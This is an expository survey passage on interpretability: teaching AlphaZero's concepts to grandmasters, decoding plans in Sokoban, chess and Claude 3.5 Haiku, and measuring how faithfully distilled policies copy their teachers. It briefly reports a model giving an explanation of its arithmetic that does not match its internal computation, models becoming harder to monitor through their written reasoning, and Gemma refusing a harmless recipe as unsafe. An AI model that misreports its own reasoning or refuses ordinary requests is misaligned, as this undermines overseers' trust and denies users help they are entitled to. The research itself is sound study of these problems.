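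The researchers first collected positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas. From AlphaZero's games, they kept the positions in which two versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, gave different best moves. They then ran the search on each position and recorded the chosen line and some inferior lines from the same search tree. The inferior lines needed clearly lower value estimates or far fewer visits, since a choice between two equally good lines could be arbitrary. Some branched off at the first move and others a few moves later.

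The next step looks for a concept vector, a list of weights with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the activations by the weights and adding up the results gives a position's score for the concept. The vector v solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_{t,j} for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

Here z⁺_t stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻_{t,j} for those at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the line and T̃ is the last branching point. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as every inferior line at every depth. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it tends to make most of them zero.

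For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 2 in the inferior one. A vector with a positive weight on the second activation and zeros elsewhere would score the chosen line higher. The layer the researchers used most has 16,384 activations, and one vector has to satisfy many such comparisons. A vector of all zeros would meet every constraint as written, so a program has to rule it out, for instance by requiring the chosen line to score higher by a fixed margin.

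The researchers also tried the method on known concepts, using labelled positions. The vectors ranked 92% of unseen examples correctly for strategic themes such as vacating a square, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Shifting AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test provides evidence that the network uses the direction when it chooses a move, but the researchers ran it only on known themes.

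### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

Most of the vectors were of no use to a learner because they represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them, first by testing whether another network could learn each concept from examples.

For each vector, the researchers looked for other positions where it scored AlphaZero's chosen line above an inferior one, and called these positions prototypes. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero's network saved during training that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions, so it could play chess but had not mastered the concept. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

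Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In one comparison, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes achieved what would have taken at least 10,000 iterations of self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also did better than the other students on the random positions. The prototypes were evidently good general chess lessons, so a student's improvement doesn't show that it learned one specific concept.

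The other filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the main directions in which the activations of each set vary. The novelty score of a vector is

min_β ‖v − Σ_{i≤k} β_i u_i^H‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ_{i≤k} γ_i u_i^A‖²,

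where u_i^H are the main directions for human games and u_i^A those for AlphaZero's. Each term is the error that remains after rebuilding v as well as possible from k directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Together, the two filters left fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

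This is a narrow definition of novelty. It compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of human games, so a concept that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use could count as new. It also represents the human games using AlphaZero's network, which may not capture everything the players had in mind.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move for each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what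 the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Before | After | Puzzles shown, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

The percentages come from the 2023 version and the counts from the 2025 version. They differ slightly for the fourth player, since 7 out of 15 is 47%.

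One player seems to have learned a concept that involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In an example from the first phase, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved, which weakens the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and get the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

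The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase, and two out of four in the third. Both were bishop moves. One forces a black rook onto a passive square before White starts to play on the other side of the board, and the other stops the opponent from advancing a pawn.

Another concept involves gaining space instead of winning back lost material. In the first phase, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a position where White was a pawn down, but missed some finer points of the plan. In a later puzzle for the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because a rook move seemed to let Black keep the extra material. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed there and White could keep advancing the pawn. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned this concept.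 They suggest it may be harder for people to learn because people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does.

### What the scores can prove

The four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. If every puzzle counts as an independent trial, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 in a Fisher exact test). But the puzzles came from only 13 concepts and four people, so the results may not be independent. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. A sign test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives p = 0.11.

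Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains and two losses with that average. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

The third phase also used different puzzles from the first, so that players could not repeat moves from memory. Assigning puzzles to the phases at random prevents deliberate bias, but with only about four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other.

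The study's most serious weakness is its lack of a control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may start looking for quieter and stranger moves, whatever concept a puzzle is about. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players look for unusual ideas anyway. They handled a similar problem with the AI students by training some of them on random positions. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games in the same way, which would have separated the effect of learning the concept from the effect of getting used to AlphaZero's style.

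The study counts a move as correct if it matches AlphaZero's, but that move isn't always the most useful one for a human player. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once by advancing a pawn. The grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw without risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's search assumes an equally strong opponent, so it rates all moves that lead to a draw equally. A player who chose a different move in such a position would score lower in the study but might do better in tournaments.

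The scoring could also miss some learning, because players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and the researchers counted those puzzles as wrong. In their abstract, Schut and colleagues fairly describe the study as preliminary and as a proof of concept. The scores could reflect grandmasters learning new concepts or learning to predict AlphaZero's moves.

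### What examples teach without words

Teaching by example avoids a loss that affects every method with a fixed vocabulary, which can't convey concepts outside that vocabulary. A decision tree can only combine existing tests, and a sentence existing words, but a set of puzzles can convey a concept that nobody has managed to describe. Chess coaches already teach this way when they give students puzzles on a theme.

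Nobody can check exactly what the learner has taken from the examples. A player who concludes "look for a quiet move that limits the opponent first" might solve as many puzzles as one who has learned the exact concept the vector represents. More puzzles could reveal a difference, but there is no written rule to compare with the vector. The players also saw AlphaZero's calculated continuations, so they may have learned specific tactics as well as, or instead of, the idea that connected the puzzles.

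The researchers describe the learned concept as a combination of better piece placement, prevention of the opponent's plans and small tactical weaknesses, but they concede that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common. To get a rough idea, they graphed how the new vector relates to vectors for known concepts and found strong links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links show which familiar concepts it is close to, but they don't define it.

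A concept taught only by example is also hard to pass on, because a grandmaster's colleague would need to study the puzzles too. The method may work only for people who are already close to understanding the concept. The researchers chose world-class players for this reason, and say that other learners may need a different kind of teaching.

### Later work on concepts in chess networks

Later studies have mostly returned to concepts people already know, but they also show that human names can be a poor fit for what a network represents. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used concept vectors like Schut's to look for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, in the 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The vectors detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy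 in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50% to 65%, not much better than guessing.

Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. That is possible, but a network might also discard a concept once it is no longer useful. A failed probe is consistent with both explanations, as it was in AlphaZero.

They also tested the network on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The strategic concepts still apply, but memorised openings don't help. Vectors trained on standard chess were less accurate in Chess960. Accuracy for knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. This suggests that the vectors had partly captured patterns specific to standard chess rather than general concepts.

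A different approach breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, each active in only a few situations, without researchers deciding in advance what the features should mean. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* did this for Leela Chess Zero. Three chess players looked at the situations in which each feature was active and rated how consistent they were. The average was 4.15 out of 5 for one type of feature, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

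The researchers then named some of the features and wrote a rule to test each name. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. When a feature for threats of checkmate by the opponent's queen was active, its rule held 67% of the time. But the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that met the rule, so its name covers far more than the feature does. The researchers attribute low figures like this 10% to several features sharing what people regard as one concept.

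*Playing Dumb* (2026) extracts features from Maia-2, a chess network trained on human games at different skill levels, and tracks how well the best feature matches each of 93 labelled chess concepts. This is a reasonable check that the features capture real chess structure, but it doesn't test the features that match no label, and any new concepts would be among those. Other studies, listed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), look for signs that chess networks plan ahead. None of this later work repeated the experiment of teaching people a new concept.

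### Coining words for machine concepts

To discuss a machine's concept, people need a name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing new words. They point out that a familiar name can mislead. When researchers found a unit in a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways they have yet to discover. New words can also be combined with existing ones, so someone could ask for an answer that has the new property but is short.

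One objection is that existing language can describe any concept, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but compare it to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Another objection is that machines' concepts will become more like ours as the machines improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a machine with abilities beyond ours is likely to have more concepts that we lack. AlphaZero provides some evidence for this, although the study of the four grandmasters doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are really new.

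Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts only the new word's numbers, using examples of answers that do and don't have the property the word should stand for. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues created a word for answers that Google's Gemma model rates as good. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the training contrasted the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by its own rating when the prompt asked for an extremely good answer in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for an extremely "not good" one. In one case, Gemma responded to a request for a tiramisu recipe by refusing to provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among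 its lowest-rated answers, so the word revealed something about how Gemma rates answers, though the difference in scores is small.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain a new word it has learned. They taught Gemma words for seven properties, including flattery, one-sentence answers and wrong answers. They trained each word on 2,100 examples without describing the property. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples.

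They then asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word, and had a stronger model summarise its replies as an instruction. They tested each instruction by using it in place of the word and measuring whether Gemma behaved the same way, which they call plug-in evaluation. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first synonym Gemma gave for each word closed only 25%.

Some descriptions passed the plug-in test even though they made no sense to people. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, a different Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

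Most of these words stood for properties that people already understand. The word closest to a machine's own concept described answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. This shows that one model can learn a concept defined by another, but the researchers did not test whether a person could learn to recognise those answers.

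## Can planning inside a neural network be read directly?

Each concept vector that researchers taught to grandmasters stood for one idea behind a move. A plan is a sequence of moves, and a network that plays without search leaves no record of one. It may not have a plan, since many rules of thumb applied to the current position could also produce moves that look far-sighted.

Researchers check for a plan in two steps. They first train a probe to predict the network's later moves from its current activations. Since a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses this information, they then edit the activations to represent a different plan and see whether the network carries it out.

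### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

Much of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers usually study a type of network from 2019 called DRC (deep repeating ConvLSTM). It keeps its memory in grids laid out like the board and updates them several times before each move. It learns by trial and error, with no search procedure and no built-in model of what its moves do. Yet DRC networks solve more levels if they get extra computing time before the first move, as a planner would.

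Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two concepts on every square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, but it predicted both concepts far better than a probe that received the square's raw contents. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan on the square it concerns.

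The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the first path runs into an obstacle and a longer one replaces it. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the player eventually did.

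For the second step, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The player normally takes the short route. To change this, they added one of the probe's vectors to the activations for a square:

g′ = g + w_k.

Here g is the square's activations, and w_k is the vector the probe uses to detect class k, such as "left" or "never". The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random vectors of similar size.

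| Layer edited | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often worked too, although their results varied widely, so part of the effect probably comes from simply disturbing those squares. The probe vectors did better in every case, and much better in the third layer.

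The levels were simple, with 25 handmade designs of each type in eight rotated or mirrored versions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and doesn't just form them, comes from looking at examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether networks in general can learn to plan.

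### Harder levels and a habit of pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then changed the activations on a single square just enough to raise the probe's output to a set level, and checked whether the next action changed to match.

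The edit worked 49.3% of the time with box directions, or 82.5% if success in any one of the alternative directions was enough. With player directions, it worked only 7.1% and 20.7% of the time by the same two measures, even though the probe predicted those directions fairly well. A probe can therefore decode something that has little influence on the network's next action.

These figures are low compared with Bush and colleagues' success in redirecting the player, but the tests were very different. They edited several squares at every step, in levels with two obvious routes. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their own edits sometimes failed because other squares still held the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan.

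The decoded plans also helped to explain why the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. On average, the decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the steps spent walking in circles. The network had evidently learned to walk in circles to gain computing time. A decision tree that copied its moves might reproduce the circles, but it would not show their purpose.

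The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares several plans and picks the most valuable one, though the researchers had low confidence in this result.

### Reading the plan without a probe

A follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the same network's plan is visible without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 grids, called channels, that make up the network's memory and found that 59 store the plan. In 30 of these, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in one particular direction. The other 29 combine several directions.

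Once they knew where the plan was, they could work out from the connections between channels how the network builds it:

1. It marks possible first steps next to the boxes and the player, and possible last steps next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
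4. If two routes for a box compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The last step shows that the network can hold two competing routes at once, which the 2024 study could not establish. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this step, both routes stayed active. They also found that the channels do not record a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner.

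To test their labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased explains only part of the difference. Editing the player's channels changed the next action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. For box channels, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had relied partly on channels that correlate with the plan but do not control it.

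Their account was also good enough to improve the network. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where paths are short. Making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

The account is still incomplete, because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5% loss shows that the channels outside the plan also matter. The network is small, with 1.29 million parameters, and its grids match the board square by square.

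### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which is much larger and keeps separate activations for each square. The version studied had 109 million parameters. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because rules of thumb are less likely to be enough for these. A probe on the network predicted the third move of the winning line, the player's next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

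To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers applied activation patching, replacing the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece. In a middle layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, would take it down only to 37%.

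The researchers also found a route the information takes. The network moves information between squares using about 1.5 million attention weights, which it recomputes for each position. One of them links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this single weight to zero reduced the odds by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%.

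This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but it does not show the full algorithm. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, or how it combines look-ahead with rules of thumb in ordinary positions. They also do not know why the opponent's reply seems to matter less than the third move. In 83% of their puzzles, the first move and the reply land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz (2025) later found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

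A network can form a correct plan and still choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes passing each layer's activations through the output stage to see which move the network would choose at that layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

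The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same change on a general set of 10,000 puzzles produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Predicting the original network's moves from its decoded look-ahead would have given the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles.

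### How a language model plans a rhyme

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts them one at a time. It has no board on which researchers can look for a plan. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, writes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised the second line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

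To find out, they built a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates the original's internal computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. The replacement keeps the original's attention, which moves information between tokens, but swaps its neurons for millions of features, similar to those that researchers extracted from Leela Chess Zero. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "rabbit". For each layer ℓ, the replacement computes

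a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ) and ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}.

The first formula calculates the feature activations a^ℓ from the network's current state x^ℓ, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The second adds up the contributions of features in this layer and all earlier ones to produce ŷ^ℓ, which approximates the output of the original network's neurons, y^ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and y^ℓ, plus a penalty for many active features. This kind of replacement is called a cross-layer transcoder because a feature can contribute to several layers.

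The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features lead to a particular output. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the replacement's errors. An arrow from node s to node t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t},

which is the activation of s multiplied by the weight of its connection to t.

The graph for "rabbit" showed that the model had represented possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than simply improvising. Features for words that rhyme with "it" were active at the line break, and they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

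As in the Sokoban studies, the researchers tested this by editing the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the new second line was "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had an effect only at the line break, so the model chose its rhyme there.

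Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan ahead, or the replacement may lack features for some of the words. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

### What the graph leaves out

A replacement often chooses a different next token from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer language model, using prompts where the original's choice was correct but had a probability below 80%. Their largest replacement, with 10 million features, chose the same token 50% of the time. This figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest replacement had 30 million features and a 21.7% error in reproducing the neurons' outputs, compared with about 11.5% for the small model.

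To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct these errors by adding back the part of each output that the features failed to reproduce. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. The graph shows the corrections as error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace back to a cause. In the graph for one unusual request, almost all the nodes on the request's tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell why the model refused it.

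A complete graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers also prune it, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. For one prompt, the graph's completeness score fell as more nodes were pruned, from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The score measures how much of the computation comes from features rather than errors or pruned nodes. The researchers then group related features by hand to make a diagram that people can follow, which probably discards more information.

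The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information the model moved but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found that this problem made the graph essentially useless in many cases.

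### Checking that the mechanism is real

A replacement can give the right output by the wrong method. It may contain extra mechanisms or lack some of the original's. Adding back the errors does not solve this, because it only makes the outputs match.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible example. In a replacement model that imitated each layer separately, features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version reduced the repeated Copenhagen steps to features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this mutual strengthening. If it also happens in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how that model works.

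*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose mechanism is known. The replacement turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The penalty for having many active features, meant to make the replacement readable, can encourage this. There is also preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

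In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" as an open problem and warn that a partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. They propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and review causal verification methods, which test a claimed mechanism by intervening on it.

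One such test used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The attribution graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku first identifies Texas and then its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". If the model had only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, this edit should not have changed the answer to "Sacramento".

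Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Their tests of individual mechanisms were also coarse, since they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the greatest effect. The rhyme experiments are therefore good evidence that the model chooses a word in advance, but weaker evidence for each arrow in the graph. According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website, other groups have since built tools for drawing these graphs for openly available models, so researchers outside Anthropic can run similar tests.

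### Written reasoning as an account of a plan

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, or can explain an answer afterwards. This text is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but it may not match what happened inside the model.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that it ended in 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had used the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned to describe this method from explanations in its training text. The method it actually used developed separately during training.

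This explanation came after the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can be more informative, because the model can use it as it continues. This helps only if the reasoning includes the important steps. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

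## How is fidelity measured?

Researchers usually check a readable copy of a planner by comparing its choices or its results with the planner's. These comparisons can conflict. A copy that nearly always makes the same choices as the planner may still fail because of one wrong choice at a critical moment. Another may get results as good as the planner's while rarely making the same choices.

### Action agreement

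As a formula, action agreement is

F = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} 1[π̂(s) = π\*(s)].

S is the set of test states, π̂ is the student, and π\* is the teacher. The bracket equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

The fidelity score depends on where the test states come from. Suppose a student copies the route planner correctly at home and at the village but wrongly takes the lane at the bridge. It scores two thirds on a test that covers all three places, but 100% on a test that uses only the planner's own trips, which never pass the bridge.

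A high score can also mean that the teacher is easy to copy. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled game-playing networks into decision trees and linear and logistic regressions. One of their Ms. Pac-Man teachers took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. They rightly treat that result as uninformative. With a more varied teacher, it helps to know what a student would score by always choosing the teacher's most common action.

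Agreement also gives every disagreement the same weight, whatever it costs.

### A student that agrees and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues built a task to show how badly this can mislead. The task lasts T = 3(k + 1) steps, where k sets the size of the board. With T = 99, k is 32 and the board is a row of 65 squares with the player in the middle. A prize of 99 points lies just below the square 31 steps to the left. A prize of 99 − α points, where α is any constant between 0 and 1, lies at the right-hand end, 32 steps away. With α = 0.5, this second prize is worth 98.5 points.

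The teacher walks left for 31 steps, goes down and collects 99 points. Suppose the only possible students are one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The left-going student copies the teacher for 31 steps, then walks past the turn and earns nothing. The right-going student disagrees with the teacher 32 times in a row, because the teacher would turn back from every square before the last, but it earns 98.5 points.

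| Student | Disagreements | Agreement before the episode ends | Return | Total regret | Average regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 97% | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Always right | 32 | 3% | 98.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The difference comes from the regrets. Most of the right-going student's steps have zero regret, because the teacher could take over and still reach the larger prize in time. Only the last step, which commits the player to the smaller prize, has a regret of 0.5, while the left-going student's single error has a regret of 99.

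Theorem 2.3 states that as the episode length T grows, the left-going student's error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but its average regret stays at 1. The right-going student's average regret shrinks, but its error rate does not.

The published proof misstates the right-going student's error rate as 1 − 1/T, which would mean 98 errors in 99 steps. On the board as drawn, the student makes 32 errors, a rate of 32/99 if the idle steps after the end count as agreement. The theorem still holds because this rate stays near one third however long the episode is.

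The example is a good argument for measuring regret, but VIPER's weights would not have solved the problem, because they use the regret of the worst action in each state. In this task, trying an unavailable move ends the episode with no reward, so every square where either student errs has the same weight of 99. Counting weighted errors would therefore still favour the left-going student.

### Average regret and return

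By the hand-over argument, a student's total regret is exactly the return it loses, so its average action regret is

ℓ(π̂) = (J(π\*) − J(π̂)) / T.

Regret adds a breakdown by state, so an engineer can see that the left-going student loses everything at one square.

Regret has to be measured in the states that the student itself reaches. The student driver who takes the bridge road and then the lane loses 15 minutes, but has a regret of only 5 on the teacher's route. Regret also depends on the teacher's Q-values, which in a trained network are estimates and may be wrong.

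Return can be measured without Q-values, and researchers often report it as a percentage of the teacher's. In one of Qian and colleagues' tests, on Lunar Lander, the decision tree agreed with its teacher in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the teacher's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but not for measuring fidelity, because a student that earns about twice its teacher's return does not copy it closely.

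Percentages are also hard to interpret when returns can be negative. Linear regression scored −1,471% in the same test. Vos and Verwer used a scale with random play at 0 and the best possible policy at 1, which makes scores easier to compare across tasks.

A student can use a completely different strategy from the teacher's with little effect on return or regret. The student that goes right earns almost all the reward, but anyone using it to predict the teacher would get the teacher's direction wrong.

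A fidelity score may also be measured on a different version of the student from the one readers see. To keep their trees readable, Qian and colleagues print them with at most three questions on a path, but they measured agreement and return on the full trees.

### A tree that outperformed its teacher

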